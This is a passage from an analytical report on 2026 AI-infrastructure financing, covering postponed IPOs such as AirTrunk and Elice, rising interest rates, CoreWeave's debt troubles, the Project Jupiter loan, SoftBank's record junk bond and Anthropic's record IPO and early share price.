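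AirTrunk also had a problem borrowing. It was seeking a loan alongside the IPO, reported as S$1.6 billion in The Business Times' *Blackstone’s AirTrunk seeks S$1.6 billion loan for Singapore IPO* (2026) and as about S$2 billion later. 杨 cites a Bloomberg report that local banks were near their limits for lending to data centres. The listing could still go ahead in the first half of 2027.

### Elice listed after all

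Korean reporting confirms Chittum's account that Elice went ahead with its IPO and that its shares fell 32% on the first day. The shares began trading on Tuesday 20 October on Kosdaq, South Korea's market for smaller companies, according to Lee's *Little-known Korean AI firm grabs spotlight as Wall Street's AI litmus test*, a 2026 article in The Korea Times. Reuters had already covered the first day of trading in *S. Korean firm's debut plunge adds to investor concerns about AI spending* (2026), so its later reference to a shelved listing, in *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*, was a mistake.

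Reuters gives the closing price as 60,500 won, while EconoTimes' *Elice Shares Close 32% Below Offer Price in Kosdaq Debut* (2026) gives 61,500 won. Only the higher figure matches a 32% fall from the offer price of 90,500 won, and it fits the percentage gain Lee reports for the next day.

Three doctoral students founded Elice in 2015 as a platform for teaching programming. It later moved into cloud computing and modular data centres, which it can build in three to six months. In the first half of 2026 it earned an operating profit of 10.3 billion won on revenue of 34.3 billion won. Its offer price valued it at about 1 trillion won, or roughly $760 million. That is about 15 times its annual revenue if the second half matches the first, a far lower multiple than Firmus wanted but a higher one than Oura wanted.

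Elice's order book is an extreme case of the inflated books described earlier. Institutions ordered almost 389 times as many shares as were available to them, and the company set its price at the top of the range. Even if only half of the offering was set aside for institutions, their orders came to about 39 trillion won, nearly 40 times the value of the entire company, so they cannot have wanted anything like that many shares. On the first day, institutions sold 35.4 billion won more of the stock than they bought, and foreign investors sold 9.1 billion won more than they bought. Their combined net sales equaled more than a fifth of the money Elice had raised.

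The market was also falling, with the KOSPI, South Korea's main share index, down 3.73% that day. Lee reports that Nicholas Tan, an analyst at Aequitas Research, said comparable AI cloud companies had lost 20% to 60% of their value in the previous month. An offer price based on those companies' September values would have looked expensive by the time trading began.

Elice's shares then rose 30% on Wednesday and 17% on Thursday, ending their third day of trading at 93,600 won, 3.4% above the offer price. Lee links the rebound to strong quarterly results from SpaceX, which has little to do with a Korean data centre company. The first day, possibly the worst Korean debut of its size, is therefore poor evidence that investors had settled on what Elice was worth.

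### Caution outside the United States

Firmus, AirTrunk and Elice show that investors' caution about AI infrastructure extended beyond American exchanges. The three cases are not independent evidence, however, because large international funds buy shares in all three countries and American bond yields affect prices everywhere. Blackstone also had money in both Firmus and AirTrunk.

Elice's debut may in turn have lowered the share prices of CoreWeave and Nebius, two AI cloud companies listed in New York. Both fell more than 5% at one point that day. The television host Jim Cramer blamed Elice, although Lee notes that concerns about CoreWeave's spending and debt had already hurt the sector.

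The companies also wanted very different things from investors. Firmus wanted them to fund data centres it had yet to build, while AirTrunk offered them income from established ones. Elice sought only about $150 million and was the only one of the three to get its money. It kept the 201.1 billion won it raised regardless of how its shares performed afterwards, and it planned to spend most of it on modular data centres and related infrastructure.

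## Interest rates, credit and the wider market for new shares

Rising interest rates hurt AirTrunk's trust because it had to compete with government bonds. They also hurt companies that promised no regular income, because higher rates lower the value of money due years from now and make borrowing for construction more expensive. 虎嗅网 mentions both effects in its account of the autumn's failed IPOs. However, the rise in official rates was small, and AI cloud companies' borrowing costs also depended on how much lenders trusted them to repay.

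### What distant revenue is worth today

A dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar today, since an investor could put a smaller sum into a safe bond now and have a dollar by then. The present value (PV) of a future payment depends on its size (C), the number of years until it arrives (t) and the yearly return that investors require (r):

PV = C / (1 + r)^t

Investors call r the discount rate. It is usually the yield on a government bond plus a premium for risk, so it can rise even if nothing about the company has changed.

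Suppose a tenant will pay $1 billion a year for 20 years, starting two years from now. The figures are invented, but the pattern resembles a long lease on a data centre that is still under construction. Because the payments are equal, the 20 separate calculations add up to a single formula:

PV = C × [1 − (1 + r)^−20] / [r × (1 + r)]

| Discount rate | First payment, in year 2 | Last payment, in year 21 | All 20 payments |
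|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $873 million | $242 million | $9.90 billion |
| 8% | $857 million | $199 million | $9.09 billion |
| Loss from the higher rate | 2% | 18% | 8% |

The tenant pays $20 billion in total, but the lease is worth only about half of that today, even at a 7% discount rate. Raising the rate by one percentage point lowers that value by another 8%, and the last payment loses far more of its present value than the first. Higher rates therefore hurt companies like SB Energy most, because it expects only a tenth of its contracted revenue in the first six years.

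The building's owner loses a larger share than the table shows, because construction costs do not fall when the discount rate rises. If the building costs $8 billion in today's money, the owner gains $1.9 billion at 7% but only $1.1 billion at 8%, a drop of 43%.

### What an extra percentage point costs

Firmus could owe $30 billion once it has built all its planned data centres. One extra percentage point of interest on that debt would cost $300 million a year, almost six times the company's revenue in the year to June 2026. That is about 6% of the roughly $5 billion of operating earnings that Firmus forecast for 2028. A rise in the interest rate from 7% to 8% would reduce what Firmus had left of those earnings after interest from $2.9 billion to $2.6 billion, or by about a tenth.

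When market rates rise, the interest on many bank loans goes up within months, while a company with fixed-rate bonds pays the old rate until it has to replace them. Firmus and SB Energy still had most of their borrowing to do, so they would pay the new rates on nearly all of it.

### The Federal Reserve and long-term yields

On 16 September the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its target for overnight interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point, to between 3.75% and 4%. All 12 voting members of its rate-setting committee supported the decision (Federal Reserve, 2026). It was the first increase since July 2023 (Xinhua, *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years*, 2026).

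The Fed was responding to inflation and a strong economy. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, said its preferred measure of consumer prices had probably risen about 3.6% in the year to August, against a goal of 2% (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). He described lending to businesses as robust and said he would be "hard-pressed" to call financial conditions restrictive. Asked about further rate rises, he said he was not "in the forward guidance business", Xinhua reported.

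On the day of the Fed's decision, Singh told the *Financial Times* about Holtec's suspended IPO, but the decision probably did not surprise Holtec's investors. They had already placed high odds on a quarter-point rise, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026).

Long-term yields matter more for financing a data centre than the overnight rate does, and they had started rising earlier. Yields on two- to ten-year US government bonds rose by around 0.35 percentage points between the Fed's meetings in late July and mid-September. According to the Fed's minutes, part of the rise was due to strong economic data and the expectation of higher official rates. Market commentary cited in the minutes also pointed to other causes, including geopolitical tension and competition for capital from companies borrowing heavily to build AI infrastructure.

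If that commentary is right, AI companies' own borrowing helped raise the rates they faced, so interest rates and doubts about AI are not wholly separate explanations for the postponements. The minutes give no estimate of how much of the increase came from AI.

In the lease example, raising the discount rate from 7% to 7.35% lowers the value of the payments by 3% and the owner's gain by about 16%. A rise of that size could justify a somewhat lower offer price, but it is far too small to explain the gap between the A$44 billion that Firmus wanted and the A$10 billion that Jun Bei Liu considered its upper limit.

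September was one of the hardest months in years for government bonds, according to the small news site Ecorazzi, which also reported that weak US employment figures at the start of October reduced expectations of further rate rises. The ten-year US yield was still 5.22% when AirTrunk's delay became known. All seven companies in the earlier table had postponed or withdrawn their IPOs before the Fed's committee next met on 27 and 28 October, so the Fed's later decisions could have influenced them only through investors' expectations.

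### CoreWeave and Nebius

CoreWeave's bonds fell much further than government bonds did. *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company had grown from three data centres to 51 in four years, largely with borrowed money, and had $50 billion of outstanding obligations. On 13 October the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya posted a chart on X showing that the yield on one $1.25 billion batch of CoreWeave bonds had briefly passed 15%. Elon Musk replied "Yikes". The next day CoreWeave's shares fell more than 15.5%.

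As with AirTrunk's trust, a higher yield means a lower price. For example, a five-year bond that pays $9 a year on a face value of $100 yields 15% if its price drops to about $80. Investors demand a yield that high only if they see a serious risk that they won't be repaid in full.

The chart showed a price that bond traders could already see and gave no new information about CoreWeave's business, but it may have alarmed shareholders who did not normally follow bonds. Luis Alvarado of the Wells Fargo Investment Institute called CoreWeave's balance sheet "relatively bad" compared with other AI cloud companies' balance sheets, which suggests that some of the problem was specific to CoreWeave.

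Investors nevertheless sold shares in many related companies on 14 October. DigitalOcean, TeraWulf and Hut 8, which also rent out computing or run data centres, each fell more than 10%. Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build data centres, fell 8.8%. Dell, which sells servers to several AI cloud companies, fell about 11.3%. A supplier with no debt problems can still suffer if its customers can no longer borrow to pay for their orders.

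CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told employees in a memo that the market sometimes "misunderstands and acts irrationally". He said the company's backlog "more than supports all of our debt obligations". Deutscher reports that the backlog was $104 billion in June, about twice the obligations. But CoreWeave has to pay for electricity, staff and equipment out of the revenue from the backlog before it can repay its debts, and some debts may fall due before the revenue arrives. Intrator's argument also depends on a few large customers, since much of the backlog comes from Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

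CoreWeave's shares fell another 8.4% on 22 October, bringing their loss for the month to more than 34%, according to Chauhan and Lakshmi (2026) in *Meta's credit risk indicator hits record high on increased AI spending plan*. Shares in CoreWeave's competitor Nebius and in the data centre operators IREN and Applied Digital also fell heavily that day.

Short sellers made paper gains of about $6 billion from 1 to 23 October by betting against CoreWeave, Nebius, IREN, Applied Digital and Core Scientific. The figure comes from the data firm ORTEX, cited in 金融界's *空头围猎新云股！Nebius(NBIS.US)等五家公司被卖空约170亿美元，空头本月浮盈60亿* (2026). Nebius accounted for $2.94 billion of the total and CoreWeave for nearly $1.7 billion.

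Short sellers of Nebius were still down $3.33 billion for 2026 after their gains in October, so they must have been down about $6.3 billion when the month began. Nebius's shares had evidently risen a great deal earlier in the year, and October's fall reversed only part of that rise. The fall would still lower the price a similar company could ask in an IPO, because buyers compare that price with the current share prices of listed companies.

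About a quarter of CoreWeave's shares were already sold short in July, according to Semafor's *Bets against AI companies spike* (2026), which used figures from the data firm S3 Partners. ORTEX put the proportion at 19.6% at the beginning of October and 23.7% on 23 October. The two firms may count differently, so it is unclear whether short selling fell between July and October. Some of the short selling may also be hedging, since funds that buy bonds convertible into shares often sell some of the company's shares short to limit their risk.

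CoreWeave's worst day was 14 October, too late to explain most of the postponements. Holtec, SB Energy, Oura, Firmus and AirTrunk had stopped or delayed their IPOs by the 13th, so the crash can have influenced only the decisions at Switch and Nscale. Wang's *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* links the crash to the delays, but a shared cause is more likely for the earlier companies. Investors who doubted that AI infrastructure companies could service their debts had reason to avoid both CoreWeave's bonds and new shares in the same industry.

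### The Project Jupiter loan

The loan market showed signs of trouble a month before CoreWeave's crash. On 18 September, three days before the Times reported SB Energy's delay, banks were privately offering the debt of Project Jupiter, the New Mexico data centre campus, at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. 钛媒体's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压* names Santander and Jefferies among the banks and notes that healthy debt normally trades close to face value. The campus is central to Oracle's $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI with computing.

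A group of banks had lent $18 billion for the project at the end of 2025 and meant to sell much of the loan to other investors. At the September prices, selling the whole loan would have cost them between $1.6 billion and $2 billion. The sale stalled, leaving the banks with more Oracle-related debt than they had planned to keep, according to the *Financial Times* report cited in 高's *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*. Banks limit how much they lend to one borrower or industry, so loans they cannot sell leave them less room to finance more data centres.

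The low price partly reflects problems specific to New Mexico and Oracle. Besides the local opposition and the blocked gas pipeline, lenders had to consider Oracle's credit rating, which S&P had cut in July to one step above junk. A week after the banks' quotes, Salas (2026), in *Oracle cites 'force majeure' on Project Jupiter seeking protection from loan debt*, reported for local public radio that Oracle had invoked force majeure, a clause that excuses a company from meeting its obligations if an event beyond its control interferes. A loan to a data centre with its permits in place and a stronger tenant might well have sold at close to full price.

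In early November an unidentified seller put about $500 million of loans to AI data centres up for sale. One of the dozen loans was connected to a site where Oracle had declared force majeure, according to Ehsan (2026), in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*. The site is part of Stargate, the $500 billion building programme of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle that also includes Project Jupiter. Ehsan thought the bids could show whether lenders were losing confidence. The decision to sell is weaker evidence, since the owner may have needed cash or held too many loans of one kind.

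### The cost of insuring Meta's debt

In October lenders also became more worried about Meta, which is far richer than CoreWeave. Investors can insure a company's debt with a credit default swap, in which they pay a yearly fee and receive compensation if the company defaults. Chauhan and Lakshmi reported that the fee for five years of cover on Meta's debt rose to a record 1.1479% a year on 22 October, or about $115,000 a year to insure $10 million of bonds. 张 reported a higher peak of 1.193% that day in *Meta未来支出承诺飙至8250亿美元，信用风险指标创历史新高*, using data from a different provider.

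Meta had just told investors that it would spend at least $135 billion on data centres and other long-term assets in 2026, $5 billion more than its previous minimum. In the third quarter it spent $2.12 billion more cash than it brought in, its first such shortfall since 2012. By the end of September it had committed to about $825 billion of future spending, up from roughly $700 billion in July, 张 reports. These commitments included $355.7 billion of leases that had not yet started and $454.5 billion of other contracts, many for computing from other companies. Unlike Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, which can rent spare computing to customers, Meta generally does not sell computing, so it would bear the cost of any excess capacity itself.

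The record fee does not mean that investors expected Meta to default. If creditors recovered 40% of their money after a default, a fee of 1.15% would cover the expected losses from a default risk of about 1.9% a year. The true risk is probably lower because the fee also includes a profit for the seller of the insurance. CoreWeave's bonds, by comparison, yielded 15%, nearly ten percentage points more than a government bond.

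The Fed's staff offer a less alarming explanation for the wide gap between large technology companies' bond yields and government yields. In the September Federal Reserve minutes, they attribute it to the large volume of new bonds and their long terms. Investors who already own plenty of bonds from one industry want a higher yield to buy more, even if they expect every issuer to repay.

### From bond prices to offer prices

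These prices can reduce the value of a company planning an IPO even if it has not borrowed anything. Shareholders get paid only after lenders, so they want a higher return. If a fund can earn 15% on the bonds of CoreWeave, which has working data centres and paying customers, it has little reason to accept an expected return of 12% on shares in a company that has yet to build most of its sites. At a discount rate of 15%, the 20-year lease in the earlier example is worth $5.44 billion, 45% less than at 7%.

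Higher bond yields also make a company's building plans less believable. If Firmus had to pay 15% interest on $30 billion, it would owe $4.5 billion a year, nearly all its forecast earnings. It would presumably build less, but then it could not earn what it had forecast.

The 15% yield is an extreme case. It was a brief peak on one batch of bonds, and lenders would treat other companies differently. SB Energy, for example, could borrow for the first half of its Ohio campus with Nvidia's guarantee.

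The fall in listed companies' shares also affects IPO pricing, because banks use those companies' valuations to set the price range for a new one. Suppose a listed AI cloud company has shares worth $30 billion, debt of $30 billion and expected earnings of $6 billion. The whole business is worth $60 billion, or ten times its expected earnings. If the shares fall 35%, as CoreWeave's did, the multiple drops to 8.25.

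Suppose a newcomer expects earnings of $3 billion and has $20 billion of debt. At ten times earnings, its business is worth $30 billion, which leaves $10 billion for shareholders. At 8.25 times, only $4.75 billion is left. The newcomer's shares lose more than half their value because it has more debt for its size than the listed company, even though its own customers and data centres have not changed. Its owners may reasonably wait to see whether the listed company recovers.

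### Postponements outside AI

AI was probably not the only problem, because the petrol station operator EG Group and Bamboo Insurance could not list as planned either, and neither company builds or supplies data centres. The *Financial Times* named both on 4 October alongside Holtec, Oura and SB Energy, according to Ecorazzi's *Wall Street’s IPO Market Loses Momentum as Investors Become More Selective* (2026). However, investors may have been wary of EG Group or Bamboo for reasons specific to those companies.

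Adding Switch and Nscale to that list makes seven companies that postponed US listings. SB Energy, Switch and Nscale clearly belong to the AI supply chain, EG Group and Bamboo clearly do not, and Holtec and Oura are debatable.

Three of the seven postponed IPOs were by data centre companies. 卜 reports that such companies were expected to account for about a third of the autumn's new share issues. If they also made up a third of the planned IPOs by number, and every company was equally likely to postpone, three or more of any seven postponements would involve data centre companies about 43% of the time. The three postponements are therefore no evidence that these companies were in special trouble.

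With so few cases, the result depends mostly on how one classifies Holtec and Oura. If both count as AI companies, and AI companies still make up a third of the calendar, the probability that five or more of the seven would be AI companies by chance is only about 5%. But a definition broad enough to include a maker of smart rings would also cover many other companies on the calendar. If it covered half the calendar, the probability would be 23%.

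The list of seven is also not a random sample, because reporters are more likely to notice a postponed data centre IPO than a postponed insurance IPO, and some companies give up before anyone hears of their plans. The decisions were not independent either, since Oura's failure made other companies more cautious.

The pattern was much clearer in the dotcom crash, when companies withdrew or postponed 20 US IPOs in the first quarter of 2000 and 85 in the second, according to 虎嗅网. The number that lowered their price range rose from 8 to 32. Of 18 companies due to list in one week of April, only one had done so on schedule by the time *Wired* reported on the delays.

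Market conditions were also harsher in 2000. The Fed had raised rates six times in less than a year, by a total of 1.75 percentage points, and the Nasdaq had already begun to collapse. When the postponements began in 2026, the Fed had raised rates once and American share prices were close to their record. A full quarterly count for 2026, sorted by industry, would test Semafor's claim better than any list of well-known companies.

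Large US listings had already become scarce over the summer, and some investors had learned to distrust a strong first day. Grice describes a pattern called "pop and drop", in which heavily oversubscribed shares jump at first and then slide as investors sell. Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, rose 460% above its offer price in its first session in Shanghai and then fell 46.7% from that peak, though investors who bought in the IPO had still nearly tripled their money.

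Interest rates and high price expectations probably slowed IPOs across the market. The prices of CoreWeave's bonds, the Project Jupiter loan and the shares of AI cloud companies fell much more than a general rise in interest rates can explain, which is the main evidence that AI infrastructure had additional problems.

### Why some investors expected no slowdown

Some investors did not expect AI spending to slow, as Wang noted in *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*. One reason was that the largest buyers were still raising their budgets. The five biggest American cloud companies planned to spend more than $750 billion on data centres and other long-term assets in 2026, according to 高, who gives a forecast of more than $1.1 trillion for 2027. Much of Meta's $825 billion of commitments is in contracts it cannot cancel.

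Customers also appeared willing to pay more for computing. Wallstreetcn, the site that published 高's article, reported in September that Oracle was renewing contracts for AI chips at a 20% premium. If there were too much computing available, renewing customers should be able to get a discount. But Oracle is only one supplier, and its renewals concern chips already running, so they are weaker evidence about demand for sites that will open in 2028.

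Others thought lenders would keep supplying the money. 高 reports that JPMorgan expected investment-grade bonds to provide more than $2.1 trillion for data centres over five years, and junk bonds and loans to riskier companies to provide another $350 billion. The Chinese brokerage CITIC Securities argued on 19 October that the market worried too much about CoreWeave and that AI cloud companies could still cover their short-term funding gap, according to a Wallstreetcn headline shown with 张's article.

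The main weakness of this view is that some of the spending depends on investors staying confident. In an internal presentation of July 2026, reported by the *Financial Times*, OpenAI expected its revenue to grow from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, but also expected to spend $278 billion more than it brought in over those years. It has to raise the difference from investors and lenders, so it might have to cut its orders even if its customers wanted more computing. 卜 adds that AI companies' prices for their models were falling and that free Chinese models were taking customers from American ones, which could make OpenAI's revenue forecast harder to meet.

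Continued spending by the largest companies would not necessarily make a smaller company's IPO succeed. On 21 October Meta, one of CoreWeave's largest customers, raised the lower end of its spending forecast for the year, but CoreWeave's shares fell 8.4% the next day.

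## Why the largest AI companies could still raise money

In the autumn that lenders lost confidence in CoreWeave, SoftBank borrowed $11.1 billion to invest in OpenAI, and Anthropic raised more in its IPO than any company before it. These two deals are the best evidence for the first half of Semafor's claim, that the main AI investments were holding up. But OpenAI postponed its own listing, and in November the shares of some of the largest AI companies fell as much as the neoclouds' shares.

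### SoftBank's junk bond

According to KSL's *Softbank Group launches over $10 billion in bonds for OpenAI investment*, SoftBank launched its bond sale on Monday 21 September. The Times reported SB Energy's delay the same day. The bonds are unsecured, so buyers have no claim on any particular asset if SoftBank stops paying. Early orders reportedly exceeded $20 billion, nearly twice what SoftBank borrowed, although bond investors can inflate their orders, as share buyers do.

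SoftBank's $11.1 billion bond sale was the largest on record by a junk-rated company, according to a Reuters report in Gulf Times, *SoftBank raises $11.1bn in world's biggest high-yield corporate bond sale* (2026). The $10 billion of dollar notes pay 8.625% for maturities of three and a half years, 9.25% for five and a half and 9.75% for seven and a half. The rest are euro notes yielding 7.125% and 8%. SoftBank will pay a little over $1 billion a year in interest on the notes.

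SoftBank had sold similar notes in June 2021 at yields of 2.125% to 5.25%. Interest rates had risen everywhere since then, but lenders had also become more worried about SoftBank. The yearly fee for insuring its debt for five years rose from about 2.8% in June 2026 to more than 4% in the week of the sale. Assuming creditors would recover 40% of their money, as in the earlier calculation for Meta, a 4% fee would cover the expected losses if the chance of default were about 6.7% a year.

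Satoru Aoyama of the rating agency Fitch said he was "positively surprised by the market appetite", but Mark Chapman of the research firm CreditSights warned that the risks to SoftBank's lenders had increased. He calculated that its stakes in OpenAI and the chip designer Arm made up three-quarters of its assets. SoftBank had also borrowed against both stakes, and the lenders on those loans would have the first claim on the shares.

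### Why a lender may accept what a share buyer refuses

An investor can think a company's shares are too expensive and still be willing to lend to it. Suppose a holding company has assets worth $100 billion and debts of $30 billion, and the total market value of its shares is the remaining $70 billion. The table shows four equally likely values for the assets when the debt falls due. All figures are invented.

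| Value of the assets | Lenders receive | Shareholders keep |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $30 billion | $170 billion |
| $100 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion |
| $50 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $0 |
| Average: $92.5 billion | $27.5 billion | $65 billion |

An investor who believes these odds should not pay $70 billion for the shares, because they are worth only $65 billion on average. The same investor could sensibly lend the company money, because lenders lose about 8% of their loan on average, less than one year's interest at the rates SoftBank is paying.

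SoftBank can repay its bondholders even if OpenAI does poorly, as long as Arm and SoftBank's other assets keep enough of their value. SB Energy's shareholders don't have that protection.

SoftBank also accepted the interest rates investors demanded, which were more than 9% on most of the bond, while SB Energy was looking for buyers at a valuation of at least $50 billion. If SoftBank had insisted on borrowing at 6%, its bond might have failed too. The sale is good evidence that investors would still finance a bet on OpenAI, but only at high interest rates.

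### Anthropic's accounts

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic filed confidentially for an IPO on 1 June, soon after raising $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The company published its prospectus on 26 October. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, but its net loss was $80.7 billion, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded.

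Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, attributes $72.4 billion of that loss to an increase in the value of Anthropic's convertible notes, so most of it did not come from running the business. Convertible notes are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $100 and lets the lender take ten shares instead of repayment. If the shares rise from $10 to $30, the lender's claim is worth $300, and the company records a $200 loss even though it has paid nothing. SB Energy's warrants caused paper losses in the same way.

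The other shareholders still bear a cost, because they will own a smaller part of the company once the notes become shares. But a company records such a loss when its value has risen. OpenAI's earlier accounts show a similar gap between net loss and operating loss. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI's net loss of $60.4 billion was nearly three times its operating loss of $20.92 billion, on revenue of $13.07 billion.

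The operating result, which leaves out the notes, is a better guide to Anthropic's business. In the second quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion. An amended prospectus on 2 November added the third quarter, when revenue reached $17 billion but the company lost $567 million, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and price cuts and discounts reduced sales by about $600 million.

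The loss came mainly from expensive computing. Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand was higher than it had expected, and buying at short notice led to a $5 billion charge, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*. A $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations also contributed. Deutscher puts the operating loss slightly lower, at $536 million. Without the donation charge and stock-based pay, Anthropic had an operating profit of $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue, compared with 19% a quarter earlier.

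Anthropic had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Google and Broadcom accounted for nearly a third of this, and Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX for more than $100 billion each. Only about $69.8 billion of the total was due by the end of September 2027, according to TMTPost's 7 November article *史上最大IPO，会被AI恐慌挡住吗？*. Anthropic had nearly twice that amount, $131.9 billion, in cash and short-term investments, so it could have waited for a better market. SB Energy and Firmus needed the money from their IPOs much sooner.

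### The sale

By early November, Anthropic's IPO was in doubt. In September investors had talked of a valuation of $2 trillion, and in mid-October Chittum relayed a long-time shareholder's prediction of $1.8 trillion. When Anthropic's slower growth became known, large investors wanted a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.6 trillion. After technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, some potential buyers discussed $1.2 trillion or $1.3 trillion, and a few as little as $1.1 trillion, TMTPost reported. On the prediction market Kalshi, the odds of an Anthropic IPO by the end of the year fell from nearly 90% to below 60%.

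Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). On 18 November it announced that it had increased the offering to 980 million shares, priced at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

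At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), which cites Axios. The original range therefore implied a valuation of roughly $1.27 trillion to $1.41 trillion. Anthropic started near the valuations that nervous buyers were discussing after the sell-off, and raised the price once it had their orders. Firmus, by contrast, started at nearly three times its last private valuation and cut the price when few buyers appeared.

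Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the banks had used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which raised the total from $81.3 billion to about $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and the rest went to existing shareholders. The comparable total for SpaceX was $86.2 billion.

Anthropic also sold $26 billion of Class N shares privately at the same price. These shares carry no votes, and their holders are mainly strategic business partners, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If the buyers included Anthropic's computing suppliers, some of that money will return to them as payment, much like the arrangements around SB Energy. But the public bought more than three times as much stock, so the IPO did not depend on such partners.

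### The share price since

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The highest trade was 68% above the lowest, and less than two weeks separated the two.

| Date (2026) | Share price | Compared with the $83 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | 34% higher |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | 17% higher |
| Week of 23 November, lowest | $73.85 | 11% lower |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | 28% higher |
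| 4 December, highest | $124.17 | 50% higher |
| 4 December, 9:47 a.m. in New York | $114.44 | 38% higher |

The first-day prices come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The late November prices come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and the December prices come from TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*.

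Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion on a fully diluted basis at the close of its first day of trading. Some reports, including *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026), gave a value of $1.3 trillion. That figure appears to count only existing shares, rather than reflect a fall from the earlier valuation of $1.5 trillion.

The banks had already taken the extra shares they had sold from Anthropic, so they no longer needed to buy them back when the price fell below $83. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026) points out that this removed a possible source of demand.

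Index funds may have contributed to the recovery. Anthropic was due to join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, when funds that track the index would have to buy its shares at any price, and other investors may have bought early in anticipation. Prices were moving so much that the gain by early December is a poor guide to what Anthropic will be worth in a year, but by then everyone who had bought in the IPO and kept the shares had made money.

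### Investors who thought it too expensive

Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told *Newsweek* that Anthropic's valuation was "too rich for our tastes". He mentioned uncertainty about the size of the market and the company's ability to fend off competitors. Ken Fisher, the founder of Fisher Investments, advised people to think twice about buying in the IPO or just after it, because a better chance to buy often comes much later.

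For a week Fisher looked right, because someone who waited could have bought at $73.85, a third less than the price of the first trade on 19 November. By 30 November, buyers could no longer get shares below the offer price. But Fisher was talking about opportunities long after an IPO, and two weeks of trading is too short a period to test that claim.

Hobbs's objection is harder to dismiss. PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, concluded that to justify the earlier valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic needed revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and had to keep 40% to 50% of it after the direct costs of providing its services. If that share fell below 35%, the company would be worth 70% to 81% less.

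Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate. It would have to grow by 50% to 60% a year for four years to reach PitchBook's range by 2030. The IPO valuation was more than 50% higher than the one PitchBook examined, so buyers were counting on faster growth, higher margins or both. The third-quarter results could be used to argue for or against those expectations, because revenue grew by nearly half in three months but computing costs took a larger share of it.

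### Why buyers accepted the price

One explanation for Anthropic's success is its revenue, which was about $35 billion in the twelve months to September. Investors could compare the company's promises with what customers were already paying, while SB Energy could offer only contracts for unbuilt data centres.

But the shares are still expensive relative to revenue. A valuation of $1.5 trillion is more than 40 times the past year's sales and 22 times annualized third-quarter sales. Oura, which was also growing fast and had recently become profitable, could not get a valuation of 11 times sales. The difference must come from expectations about growth. Oura expected its revenue to rise 90% in a year, while Anthropic's had more than tripled in two quarters.

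The scarcity of shares in leading AI developers probably helped. TMTPost reported that large investors saw Anthropic as one of the few ways to invest directly in such a company. OpenAI's decision to wait removed the most obvious alternative, and Anthropic sold only about 6% of its fully diluted shares to the public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the week of Anthropic's IPO that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), though he has an interest in saying so because OpenAI still has shares to sell.

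Scarcity would also explain why neoclouds and data centre developers had more trouble. A fund that wants to own data centres can choose among CoreWeave, Nebius, Equinix and many others, so it does not need to buy a new listing at the price its owners want. An OpenAI IPO would test this explanation. If Anthropic's shares fell because investors sold them to buy OpenAI's, part of Anthropic's current price would have come from the lack of alternatives.

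Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individuals, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). This widened the pool of buyers but cannot have decided the outcome. Even if individuals took the full 20% of the $81.3 billion, institutions still bought about $65 billion of shares, more than all companies except SpaceX raised in US IPOs in the first half of the year.

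Anthropic's plans for the money may also have reassured buyers, since nearly all of it went into the business. Existing shareholders supplied 2.4% of the 980 million shares, compared with 73% at Oura, and Anthropic's insiders kept almost everything they owned.

Buyers of Anthropic's shares accepted little control over the company. Its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of its directors. Some of Holtec's prospective investors worried about Kris Singh's voting control, but Anthropic's case suggests that investors will overlook weak voting rights if they want the shares enough.

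### Did other companies stand aside?

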